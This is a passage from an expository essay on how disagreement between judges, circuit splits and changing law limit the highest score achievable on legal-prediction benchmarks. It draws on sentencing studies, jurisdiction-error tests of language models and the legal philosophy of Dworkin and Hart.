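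Zambrano tested whether models predict rulings better when they account for the judge's identity, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of the 13 presiding judges who had ruled on more than 300 children, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by all other judges. The inputs, which a language model extracted from the judgments, included what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, and practical matters such as housing and work.

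The paper's main comparison is between macro-F1 scores of 92.85 for the best single-judge model and 82.63 for the general one, but Zambrano measured them on different cases. The first score comes from 63 rulings by one judge, whom he calls Orillon to comply with French privacy law, and the second from 2,376 rulings by many judges. In a second run, the same kind of single-judge model scored 86.54 on Orillon's 63 rulings, and the general model scored 88.59 on them.

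Comparing the models on the same judge's test cases gives a fairer picture. Zambrano did this with three standard machine-learning methods.

| Method | Judges whose own model beat the general one | Average gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | About 5 points |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | About 3 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | About 6 points |

Knowing the judge's identity plausibly added three to six points, and the single-judge models achieved this gain with a small fraction of the training data. But individual results are noisy. On Judge Kochias's 72 test rulings, a random forest trained on a different judge's rulings scored 92.14, more than seven points above the model trained on Kochias's own rulings.

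Two features of the design probably inflate the gain. First, French appeal courts did not assign these cases at random across the country, and the thirteen judges sat in different cities, so a judge's own model may have learned local practice or a local mix of families. Second, the dataset counts each child separately, with nearly two children per case on average, and Zambrano describes setting aside a fifth of the rulings for testing but does not mention keeping siblings together. If one sibling was in the training set and another in the test set, the judge's own model had in effect been trained on part of the answer, while the general model, trained on other judges' cases, had not.

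Most of the predictability came from the parents' requests, since French judges can't award more than the parties ask for. The general random forest's score fell from 0.79 to 0.61 without those requests and the child's preferences. The identity of the judge hardly matters when only one parent wants the child to live with them, so a benchmark full of such cases will have a high ceiling even if the judges disagree with each other's rulings.

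Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, whose 2020 work Zambrano summarizes, gave a model only the surnames of the judges on each case at the European Court of Human Rights, and it predicted the outcome correctly 65% of the time. This figure overstates the influence of individual judges. The judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate that country, and some countries lose far more often than others.

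Since 2019, France has made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. A benchmark builder there would have to leave the names out or use pseudonyms as Zambrano did.

A model may not be judge-blind even when names are left out, because other details can reveal who the judge is. In the asylum study by Barale and colleagues, the judge's identity was the strongest predictor, but the hearing date also helped, and a date and a court location can narrow the possible judges to a few. When the researchers restricted the data to the six judges with extreme grant rates, their model's F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8, although the law and the quality of the files had not changed. A model could likewise exceed the judge-blind ceiling on a benchmark whose case summaries keep the date,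 the courthouse or a judge's favourite phrases.

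## Differences between judges in the length of sentences

Asylum grant rates are consistent with a wide range of ceilings because we don't observe two judges deciding the same claim. Some researchers who study criminal sentences have avoided this problem by giving the same case files to dozens or hundreds of judges. Others have compared judges who are randomly assigned real defendants. The two methods lead to very different conclusions about how predictable a sentence is.

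Sentence lengths also differ from grants and refusals in that a prediction can be nearly right. If a judge imposes 60 months, a prediction of 57 is much better than one of 12. The best prediction depends on how the benchmark scores errors. Suppose five judges would give the same defendant 12, 12, 24, 36 and 96 months, and the answer key contains one of these sentences, chosen at random. If the benchmark uses the average absolute error, the model should answer 24, the median, and will miss by 21.6 months on average. If it squares the errors, the model should answer 36, the mean. If it rewards only exact matches, the model should answer 12, which is right two times in five. A ceiling for sentence lengths is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

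Besides prison terms measured in months, judges impose probation, fines and life terms, and there is no obvious way to convert a $5,000 fine into months. A prison term can also have two lengths, the one the judge announces and the one the prisoner serves.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same, and divide it into three kinds. Suppose the judges of a court give a certain robber eight years on average and a certain fraudster four. A judge who gives them ten and six is two years harsher than the court on both, which is level noise. A judge who gives them ten and two is as severe as the court on average, but harsher on robbery and more lenient on fraud, which is pattern noise. A judge who gives the robber eight years on Monday but would have given nine on Thursday shows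 occasion noise.

If an answer key holds one judge's sentence per case, three kinds of difference are label noise: how severe judges are in general, how they react to particular kinds of case, and how the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. The distinction matters because a model can learn the first two from a judge's past sentences, general severity fairly quickly and reactions to particular kinds of case more slowly. Information about the judge's outlook doesn't help predict the day-to-day variation.

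### The same files in front of many judges

In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont to sentence the same 20 defendants on paper. The judges received real presentence reports with altered names and dates. Probation officers prepare these reports about an offender and the crime. Partridge and Eldridge chose the reports to resemble the courts' ordinary work.

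In the extortion and racketeering file, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. They varied widely even apart from the extremes, with 12 of the 45 judges giving at least 15 years and another 12 giving eight or less. The median was ten years. Even with access to all 45 sentences, a model that predicted ten years would miss a randomly chosen one by at least 2.4 years on average.

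The judges also disagreed about whether to imprison people. They were unanimous in only four of the 20 cases, and in all four they chose prison. When Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case, the remaining judges still disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20.

To find out whether some judges were generally harsher than others, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 of the cases from most to least severe and averaged each judge's ranks. Only three of the 50 judges were consistently at one end. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was near the middle, 26 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. If the ranks had been assigned at random, about 27 judges would have had averages that close to the middle. Apart from a few judges at the extremes, general severity therefore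 explained little of the disagreement, and the rest was pattern or occasion noise.

Partridge and Eldridge stressed that each judge could have had a rational and consistent approach, but they could not identify groups of judges who shared one. Judges with at least five years on the federal bench disagreed about as much as newer judges did, whereas the refugee judges in Norris's Canadian study grew more consistent with time.

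A larger national survey made it possible to measure the different kinds of noise. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), professional interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their offices in late 1979. The main analysis covers 208 of them, who each sentenced the same 16 invented offenders. A card listed seven facts about each offender. One was an accomplice aged 18 to 24, with no record, who pleaded guilty to a bank robbery that seriously injured someone and yielded less than $1,000. The judges could choose any mix of prison, supervision and fine, and stated how long the offender should actually serve.

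The average prison term was seven years. On a University of Chicago podcast, the host said that the judges were unanimous about prison in only three of the 16 cases, and that in one case where the average sentence was 8.5 years, the longest was life.

Clancy and colleagues divided the variance of the sentences (their average squared distance from the overall mean) into three parts: differences between cases, differences in how severe judges were across all 16 cases, and everything else. The last column of the table below is the square root of the share that comes from differences between cases. This is the highest correlation a judge-blind model could reach with an answer key that held one judge's answer per case.

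| Part of the sentence | Explained by the case | Explained by the judge's general severity | Everything else | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% | 0.67 |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% | 0.10 |
| Amount of the fine | 4% | 38% | 58% | 0.20 |

On these figures, no system could predict supervision or fines from the cards with any success, partly because none of the seven facts on the cards covers what the offender could afford to pay. A benchmark that asked a model for the fine based on an equally thin summary would have the same problem.

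"Everything else" mixes pattern and occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each case only once. Clancy and colleagues found that part of it followed a pattern. Judges differed most in how they treated bank robbery compared with fraud, and next in how much weight they gave a criminal record. Judges' differing reactions to six features of the cases accounted for 22.8% of the variance in prison terms. That falls to about 15% after allowing for chance, which inflates the figure because each judge's six reactions were estimated from only 16 sentences.

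The judges also disagreed about the goal of a sentence. When interviewers asked for the main goal of a particular sentence, a majority agreed on it in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation.

### The smallest possible error

On the 16 cards, a model that did not know which judge was sentencing could explain at most 45% of the variance in prison terms. A model that also knew each judge's general severity could explain about two thirds, and one that knew how each judge reacted to the six features could explain about 80%.

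Totals published by Clancy and colleagues imply that judges' prison terms for the same case had a standard deviation of about 4.3 years. Differences in general severity alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, and everything else about 3.5 (variances add, but standard deviations do not). If the terms followed a normal distribution, the best possible prediction made without knowing the judge would be off by 0.8 of a standard deviation on average, or about 3.4 years. Knowing the judge's general severity would reduce the average error to 2.8 years.

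A model that ignored the cards and always answered "seven years" would miss by about 4.6 years on the same assumption. Its error would be only a little over a year larger than that of a perfect model that doesn't know who the judge is, so a benchmark built this way would need many cases to show that one model was better than another.

Kahneman and colleagues wrote in an essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, that the sentences of two randomly chosen judges in the 1981 study differed by more than 3.5 years on average. If sentences followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.3 years, the average difference would be 4.9 years. Sentences don't follow a normal distribution, and a small number of very long terms could explain the lower figure, because they raise the standard deviation much more than they raise the average difference between two judges.

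The essay's average gap of 3.5 years between two judges' sentences puts bounds on the best possible average error, whatever the distribution of sentences. Two sentences can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the median, so the best average error is at least half the average gap, or 1.75 years. It is at most the whole gap, 3.5 years, because one judge's sentence can't predict another's better than the best single answer does. If the distribution were normal, the best average error would be about 2.5 years. On the 1981 cases, a model that missed by 2.5 or 3 years on average might be close to the best possible score.

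The 45% applies only to those 16 cases, which the researchers designed to be very different from one another. Every offender had either no record or a record of 12 arrests and four convictions, and every crime involved either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. If the cases had been half as far apart and the judges just as noisy, the case would have explained only about 17% of the variance. The smallest average error in years would not have changed, so it carries over better to other sets of cases. It may not carry over exactly, because judges probably differ by more years when sentences are longer.

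### A judge's own inconsistency

The figures from Clancy and colleagues' survey already include occasion noise, because the sentence a judge gives on a particular day reflects how the judge felt that day. It is impossible to tell how much of the disparity this explains. It does weaken their argument that the survey understated real disparity because it did not measure how a judge's sentences change over time. Some of the occasion noise may even look like general severity, because each judge sentenced all 16 cases in a single interview, and a judge in a bad mood that morning would seem harsh in every one.

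Separating a judge's own inconsistency from principled disagreement between judges requires asking the same judge to sentence the same case twice. McFatter (1986), in *Sentencing Disparity*, had nine state judges from Louisiana and Texas sentence the same cases on two occasions. For most of the 13 crimes, the judges' own inconsistency contributed more to the disparity than principled disagreement did. But slides on noise published by the National Academies list pattern noise, which is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, as the largest of the three kinds of noise. Nine judges are too few to settle the matter. If McFatter is right, a model given the judge's identity and a perfect record of that judge's past decisions would still make much of the same error.

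### The objection to paper defendants

When judges sentence from a file for a study, they don't meet the defendant, and nobody serves the sentence. Partridge and Eldridge treated the two parts of this "paper defendant" problem separately.

They were less worried about the lack of a hearing. A defendant who makes a good impression would probably get a shorter sentence from most judges, which would lower the sentences without bringing them closer together. Meeting the defendant would reduce the spread only if it made harsh judges more lenient and lenient ones harsher.

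Partridge and Eldridge were more concerned that judges who know nothing depends on their answers may think less carefully and give more extreme sentences. If so, the spread should shrink in familiar kinds of case, where judges can rely on habit. They looked at eight cases involving common crimes and at the 32 judges who had been on the bench for more than five years, and found about the same spread. They also pointed out that their experiment left out one source of disagreement in real courts, where different probation officers might describe similar defendants differently. In the experiment, all 50 judges read the same report.

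The 1981 cards are easier to criticize because they contained seven facts instead of a full file. Clancy and colleagues replied that, according to earlier research, judges and parole officials base their decisions on no more than about five factors. They still advised readers to treat the figures as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures.

*Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) reports on 232 candidates in a Polish examination for future judges. Each had 390 minutes to read the same court file of more than 100 pages, write a judgment and justify the sentence. Their careers depended partly on the result, which removes much of the problem of careless answers. According to the University of Cambridge, 54% of them gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At these rates, two randomly chosen candidates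 would pick different types of sentence about 61% of the time, and a model could match a randomly chosen candidate's choice at most 54% of the time on average. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

High stakes don't eliminate disagreement, but the candidates were at the start of their careers, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Some may also have chosen the sentence they thought the examiners would most easily accept, which could make the spread larger or smaller than in a courtroom.

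### Real defendants assigned at random

Random assignment also lets researchers compare the average sentences that judges in the same courthouse give real defendants. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987.

As with grant rates, a judge-blind model's average error on each judge's sentences must be at least the gap between that judge's average sentence and the model's average prediction. If judges' averages are normally distributed, a typical gap of 4.9 months between two judges implies an average error of at least 3.5 months. The true error must be larger, because averaging each judge's sentences removes almost all pattern and occasion noise.

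The survey and the court data both measure general severity. The 1981 survey figures imply that two judges differed by about 2.9 years, or 41% of the average term, compared with 17% in the real courts. The difference could come from the paper exercise or from the cases, since the court data include defendants who were acquitted or received no prison time, and lawyers may settle part of the outcome before sentencing. If the other kinds of noise were smaller in real courts by the same proportion, the case would explain about 82% of the variance instead of 45%. Checking this requires several judges' views of the same real defendant. Some courts have collected such views in sentencing councils, where a judge discusses a case with colleagues before passing sentence. Clancy and colleagues cite Diamond and Zeisel's study of councils in Northern Illinois and Eastern New York, which found serious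 disparity, but they note that it covered only those two federal districts.

BI Norwegian Business School reports that, in the study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, judges often depart from their usual strictness in particular cases. These departures tend to cancel out, so researchers can still use random assignment to study the effects of prison. They don't cancel out in a benchmark, where a model that predicts two years too many in one case and two too few in the next has made two errors.

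### Changes in the rules

The surveys and the 17% figure come from a time when federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. The Federal Sentencing Guidelines took effect in November 1987. They place each offender in one of 258 boxes, based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. In most boxes, the top of the sentencing range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater, and judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances. Anderson and colleagues found that the typical gap between two judges fell to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–1993.

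In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal Sentencing Guidelines advisory. To study how differences between judges changed afterward, Yang linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014). In the 2013 draft, Yang reported that these differences had doubled.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges in 30 large cities with the average for their city. It measured the percentage difference between each judge's sentences and the bottom of the Guidelines range, which removes many of the differences between cases. The Chicago data covered 24 judges and 2,951 cases, or about 123 per judge, according to Law360. Vice News reported that the spread between judges had grown in 25 of the 30 cities (*Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30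 cities*). The Commission left out cases decided by a mandatory minimum and defendants who received shorter sentences for cooperating with prosecutors. A benchmark that included these cases would probably have a higher ceiling, since a mandatory minimum leaves a judge less choice.

The most recent of these comparisons is *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* (September 2021), by TRAC, a research centre that collects federal court records. It covers 159 federal courthouses. In half of them, the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in five the difference was over 60 months. TRAC notes that special circumstances might explain some of the gaps. Its figures aren't comparable with the 3.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found, because TRAC compared the medians of all the judges in a courthouse, while Anderson and colleagues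 estimated the difference between two typical judges' averages.

In seven courthouses, every judge had the same median sentence, but as with equal grant rates, the judges could still disagree about a particular defendant.

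## Circuit splits as a source of conflicting answers

In a circuit split, the law differs between regions, and the judges within each region mostly agree on what it is. By contrast, two judges in one courthouse who would give the same defendant different sentences are applying the same law. Because of circuit splits, an answer key can correctly contain both a yes and a no to the same question.

### How a split begins and ends

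As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains, a panel's first published ruling on an unsettled question of federal law binds every trial judge in the circuit and every later panel. It stands until the full court overrules it en banc, the Supreme Court decides the question, or Congress changes the law. A panel in another circuit can reach the opposite result, which then binds the judges in that circuit.

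In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that members of a majority group who sue for discrimination at work, such as white or heterosexual employees, must show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer is the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Minority employees did not have to show this. The Sixth, Seventh, Eighth and Tenth Circuits adopted the rule. The other seven regional circuits did not apply it, and the Third and Eleventh expressly rejected it, according to the law firm Benesch.

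Marlean Ames, a heterosexual employee of Ohio's youth corrections department, sued after losing out to gay colleagues. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, ruled against her because she had neither shown that gay people made the decisions nor offered statistics showing a pattern of discrimination against heterosexual staff. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, would have required neither. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Sixth Circuit's requirement and vacated its judgment (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*).

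Sixth Circuit Judge Raymond Kethledge had called the rule "a deep scratch" across the surface of the discrimination statute but still voted with the panel. Any two Sixth Circuit judges would almost always have agreed that the rule applied, even if both thought it was wrong. They might still have disagreed about whether a particular employee had shown enough to satisfy it, so label noise remains when judges apply a settled rule to facts.

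### Questions that leave out the court

Suppose ten circuits have ruled on a question, six saying yes and four saying no. If a benchmark question doesn't name a circuit and the answer key uses the rule of a circuit picked at random, the best strategy is to always answer yes, and the ceiling is 60%. If the question names the circuit, a model that knows the law can score close to 100%. Two of the ten circuits picked at random disagree 53% of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses do, but a lawyer who knows which circuit's law applies can look up the answer.

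The 60% ceiling assumes that each circuit is equally likely to supply the recorded answer. *Quantifying the Significance of Circuit Splits in Petitions for Certiorari* (Grundfest, 2024) proposes measuring a split by the share of the affected disputes that each circuit governs. If the four "no" circuits hear 70% of the relevant cases and the recorded answer comes from a random case, the best answer changes to "no" and the ceiling rises to 70%.

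A careful lawyer asked the question without being told the circuit would say that the answer depends on where the case is, but a yes-or-no answer key gives no credit for that response. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes grading such answers as correct. In one example, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heat asks a question without saying where the home is. An answer that states one universal deadline fails, and so does a refusal to discuss housing law. The paper's sample answer explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

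When a question doesn't specify a jurisdiction, models often assume one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the assumed jurisdiction depends on the language of the question, and that an answer can be fluent and plausible but about the wrong country.

Questions that don't specify a circuit probably explain little of the eleven-point gap between the best LegalBench score and 100%. If the circuits split six to four on every such question, these questions would have to make up more than a quarter of the benchmark to account for the whole gap. But most LegalBench tasks ask about a contract or other text supplied with the question.

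### Circuits that have not ruled

Naming the circuit in a benchmark question helps only if that circuit has a rule on the issue. *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* (Beim and Rader, 2024) draws on 136 splits that began between 2005 and 2013. The average split involved five circuits, which leaves about seven of the twelve regional circuits without a rule. In those seven, the first panel to face the issue may choose either side, and until it does, trial judges may too. Answering a benchmark question about one of these circuits therefore means predicting how its courts will rule.

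Judges' politics matter more in circuit splits than in routine cases. For 119 of the splits, Beim and Rader compared how often Democratic and Republican appointees took a given side when their circuit first decided the question. The median gap was 19 percentage points, compared with 4 to 15 points in earlier studies of ordinary appeals votes. For bans on affirmative action in college admissions, the gap was 91 points.

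Suppose 60% of Democratic appointees and 41% of Republican appointees would answer yes to a question with the median gap. If panel members vote independently, a panel of three Democratic appointees will say yes 65% of the time and a panel of three Republican appointees will say no 63% of the time. A model given the panel's makeup can be right about 64% of the time. Without that information, it will do barely better than guessing if the two kinds of panel are equally likely. A forecaster can also consider how other circuits have ruled, because judges read those decisions, though they don't have to follow them.

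For a typical split, the ceiling stays well below 100% even if each question names one of the twelve circuits at random, because some circuits haven't decided the issue. If five circuits have settled answers and forecasts for the other seven are right 65% of the time, the ceiling is about 80%. A benchmark builder could leave out the seven, record their answer as "open", or wait and score forecasts against what the panels eventually decide. Using the majority rule in the answer key for those circuits would record an answer that no court there has given.

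### Why counts of splits differ

The Congressional Research Service lists 97 splits that arose or widened in 2025 and were still open in July 2026. The list counts decisions, so two rulings on the same question would appear twice. It covers only topics of interest to Congress and decisions in which the court acknowledged the conflict in its opinion. Beim and Rader started from the *Seton Hall Circuit Review*, a law journal whose editors search a legal database for key terms and read the results. They describe their 136 splits as a small sample of existing splits. Neither source gives the total number of splits or the share of legal questions affected, which a ceiling for a whole benchmark would require.

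The circuits on each side of a split can be hard to count. Sources agree that five circuits applied the background circumstances rule, but the number that rejected it depends on what counts as rejection. Colorado Lawyer (2025) lists five circuits that did not apply the rule but omits the two that expressly rejected it.

| Who counts as rejecting the rule | Split | Best answer without a circuit | Ceiling |
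|---|---|---|---|
| Only circuits that expressly rejected it | 5 to 2 | Rule applies | 71% |
| Circuits listed by Colorado Lawyer | 5 to 5 | Either | 50% |
| All circuits that did not apply it | 5 to 7 | Rule does not apply | 58% |

Lawyers also have reasons to exaggerate or deny splits, because a conflict makes the Supreme Court more likely to take a case. Ames's lawyers told the Court that the circuit conflict was entrenched. Ohio, which had won in the lower courts, replied that the circuits differed mostly in wording and had no meaningful split. A benchmark builder who relied on either side's filings would get a biased label, so someone has to read the rulings.

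The depth of a split also affects how much it helps to name the circuit in a question. Lawyers call a split deep when many circuits have taken sides and shallow when few have. A one-to-one split and a five-to-five split both give a 50% ceiling if the answer key uses only circuits that have ruled. But if the question names the circuit, the answer is settled in ten circuits for the five-to-five split and in only two for the one-to-one split.

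### When new law overtakes the key

*Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (Beim and Rader, 2019) finds that the Supreme Court resolved about a third of the splits that arose between 2005 and 2013, all within three years of their start. The rest kept producing litigation, and their chances of resolution did not rise with time. *Which Splits?*, a study in the *California Law Review*, finds that the Court is increasingly likely to let splits linger as it takes fewer cases each year. It does sometimes resolve older conflicts, as when it rejected the D.C. Circuit's 44-year-old rule in Ames's case.

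If a benchmark had 100 questions about new circuit splits, each naming a circuit that has ruled, Beim and Rader's figures suggest that the Supreme Court would resolve about 33 of them within three years. If the Court rejected the recorded answers to half of those 33 questions, 16 or 17 answers would be out of date.

An outdated answer key can give higher scores to models with outdated knowledge. Suppose a benchmark builder recorded in 2024 whether the background circumstances rule applied in each of the twelve regional circuits, with five yeses and seven noes. A model whose training ended that year could score 100%. A model that knows the 2025 ruling rejected the rule would correctly answer no for all twelve circuits and score 58%.

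The Supreme Court's vote margin does not affect the new answer key. In June 2026 the justices voted five to four in resolving a split over when federal courts can hear challenges to state court judgments, according to Dykema's *Last Month at the Supreme Court* (2026). That ruling binds lower courts as firmly as the unanimous one in Ames's case, although it would have been much harder to forecast.

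The date of the events can matter as much as the date of the question. When the Supreme Court interprets a statute, its reading generally applies to earlier events in open cases, as it did for Ames. A new statute often applies only from its own date. Before 2018, federal law required an extra 25 years for a second gun charge, even for a first-time offender who faced both charges together. Congress ended that for first-time offenders but did not shorten sentences already imposed. Circuits then disagreed about whether the change could justify early release, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that it could not, as the law firm Dorsey reports. Question writers therefore need to include the sentencing date when asking about the penalty and specify the law before or after that ruling when asking about early release.

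The date of the events may not be enough to determine which law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on the transition rules for China's Civil Code. The old law generally governs disputes over events before the Code took effect. But if the parties signed a contract before then and performed it afterwards, the Code governs a dispute about the later performance. If a question gives only the date of the contract, either law could apply.

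### Testing models on place and date

*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, points out that most legal benchmarks assume a fixed governing rule and measure how well a model applies it. Some recent tests instead change the place or the date and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek 312 questions about German statutes, each tied to a date. Without outside sources, the models did much worse on statutes that had changed after the models were trained. Web search helped unevenly and led models to prefer newer provisions even when an older version governed the facts. Performance improved substantially on every type of question when the system extracted the date of the facts and searched only the versions in force then. The models had lost points because they lacked information that a benchmark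 or search tool can supply, not because the ceiling was low.

*CrossLex* (2026) uses questions that apply the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. Each question had to pass a check for consensus among several models and a review by legal professionals. The consensus check probably removes some bad questions, but it may also remove good ones on which the law is unclear, so we could infer little about legal questions in general from high agreement on the final set.

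Conflicting authority remains difficult for current systems. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practicing lawyers wrote research questions and listed the points an answer must contain to pass. Across the models tested, 28.4% of answers passed, but only 20.7% did on questions that required reconciling authorities, such as conflicting precedents or different jurisdictions. Every model did worse on these questions, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On questions about whether a rule was still good law, 27.3% passed, close to the overall rate. The models may be worse at reconciling authorities, or the lawyers' lists may be more open to argument where courts disagree. To separate these explanations, a second set of lawyers would have to write lists for the same questions.

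A model can use the wrong jurisdiction even when the question names the right one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three Medicaid income limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered all 153 items twice from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times on 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10.

If Feng had counted every wrong answer that matched another state's figure, the totals would have been 47 and 37. Many of those answers also matched the correct state's own figure from an earlier year or under a different reporting convention. For example, Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matched Iowa's current limit, but it also matched Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Without Oklahoma's past figures, a scorer would have recorded that Claude confused the two states, when it may only have given an outdated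 figure.

Legal benchmarks need the same kind of history. For the question in Ames's case, a useful entry might look like this.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Must a majority-group employee show "background circumstances" to bring a discrimination claim? |
| Court | Sixth Circuit |
| Date of the law | January 1, 2024 |
| Answer | Yes |
| Other circuits | Yes in the Seventh, Eighth, Tenth and D.C.; expressly rejected in the Third and Eleventh; not applied in the First, Second, Fourth, Fifth and Ninth |
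| Later history | The Supreme Court rejected the rule on June 5, 2025, so the answer is now no in every circuit |

When the law changes, the builder should add a new dated answer and keep the old one. If the correct answer was yes in January 2024 but has since changed, the grader can then mark yes as out of date for a question about today's law and still accept it for a question about January 2024.

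## Whether disagreement between judges is noise, error or open law

Statisticians also call the Bayes error irreducible because no model can reduce it, but the judges who supply the answer key may be able to. If the two judges in the deposit case noticed the section they had overlooked, all three would agree and the ceiling would rise. But if judges disagree because nothing in the law answers the question, only a new statute or a binding precedent will make them agree. An 80% ceiling could therefore reflect mistakes, open law or both. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether hard legal questions have right answers, which legal philosophers have disputed for more than a century.

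### Whether every case has a right answer

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community disagrees about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few legislators thought about the question when they voted. Dworkin held that the case may well still have a right answer. Lawyers treat a contract as either valid or not valid, with nothing in between. Their failure to agree doesn't prove that there is no answer, just as historians' uncertainty about whether Richard III murdered the princes doesn't prove that there is no fact about it.

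Dworkin used a comparison to answer the objection that a physical event would settle the question about Richard, but none would settle the one about the contract. Suppose some scholars discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, so whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth has no answer. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains David's later behaviour. One answer will usually explain it better, even if the scholars can't agree on which.

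Dworkin thought that law resembles the looser game. On this view, a claim about the law is true if the theory that best justifies the settled law supports it. A theory can be better because it fits more of the settled law or because it is better political morality. Dworkin thought that ties on fit alone would be "so rare as to be exotic" in a mature legal system. He accepted that the test of political morality would not help moral sceptics choose between theories.

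Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends a similar conclusion without relying on Dworkin's claim that moral principles are part of the law. He imagines a statute that lets the government cancel a contract if the contractor "bliks", without defining the word. Capps argues that even this case has a right answer, because Congress has failed to make any law and so the contractor should win. When a legal test lists factors for a judge to balance but gives them no weights, Capps thinks the judge must find the weights in the best theory of the values behind the test. That may produce a right answer in principle, but judges will disagree about which theory is best, and a benchmark builder has no way to check which of them is right.

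Capps reports a broad consensus among legal scholars that the law does run out. The Supreme Court majority took the other side in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), writing that every statute has a "single, best meaning". The dissenters thought Congress's instructions sometimes run out, leaving a policy choice.

Even Dworkin made an exception for cases where a statute allows, say, three to five years in prison, because he thought the judge has no duty to choose either the maximum or the minimum. On his account, much of the disagreement in the sentencing studies would therefore involve no error, as long as the judges stayed within the legal range. Capps also excludes the choice of remedy from his main claim, but he thinks a judge who decides on prison has an ideal length to aim for.

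### Discretion and prediction

Hart's position in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) lies between Dworkin's and the sceptics'. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called the plain cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Judges have to choose in the penumbra, and two judges can choose differently without either making a legal error.

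The boundary of the core is also open to dispute. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains that this example challenges the idea that the ordinary meaning of words fixes a core at all, since it's unclear whether the rule should exclude the truck even though it is plainly a vehicle. A benchmark builder who followed Hart and removed the penumbral questions would need lawyers to identify them, and those lawyers might disagree about which questions are penumbral.

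The American legal realists went further than Hart. Fischman quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose work inspired them, defining law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Jerome Frank wrote in 1930 that law consists of past decisions and guesses about future ones. Many realists thought that judges followed regular patterns that the official rules didn't explain. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* (2022) examines two of the causes they proposed, factors outside the law and the "working rules" that officials follow in practice. In the deposit case, before the third judge arrived, the working rule was that the cheque had to reach the tenant within 30 days, whatever the statute provided.

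Hart replied that the realists exaggerated, according to Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law* (2020). A ban on vehicles in a park can be unclear about roller skates and still clearly cover cars.

Suppose two of three judges refuse to enforce Tom's contract and the third would enforce it. The status of the recorded ruling depends on whether we treat their disagreement as noise, error or open law.

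| View | What the split means | What the answer key contains | What an ideal model would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | One or two of the judges are wrong | A label that may be mistaken | The right answer, even if most judges reject it |
| Hart, if the question is in the penumbra | Nobody need be wrong | One of two acceptable answers | Either |
| Realists | The judges decide differently | An event to forecast | The most likely ruling |

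The same views apply to a judge who would refuse to enforce the contract on Monday and enforce it on Thursday. On Dworkin's view one ruling is wrong, while on Hart's both can be lawful, though the losing party could still complain of unequal treatment. Fischman notes that scholars disagree about whether such inequality is an injustice in itself or only evidence that one ruling was wrong.

### The trade-off between error and open law

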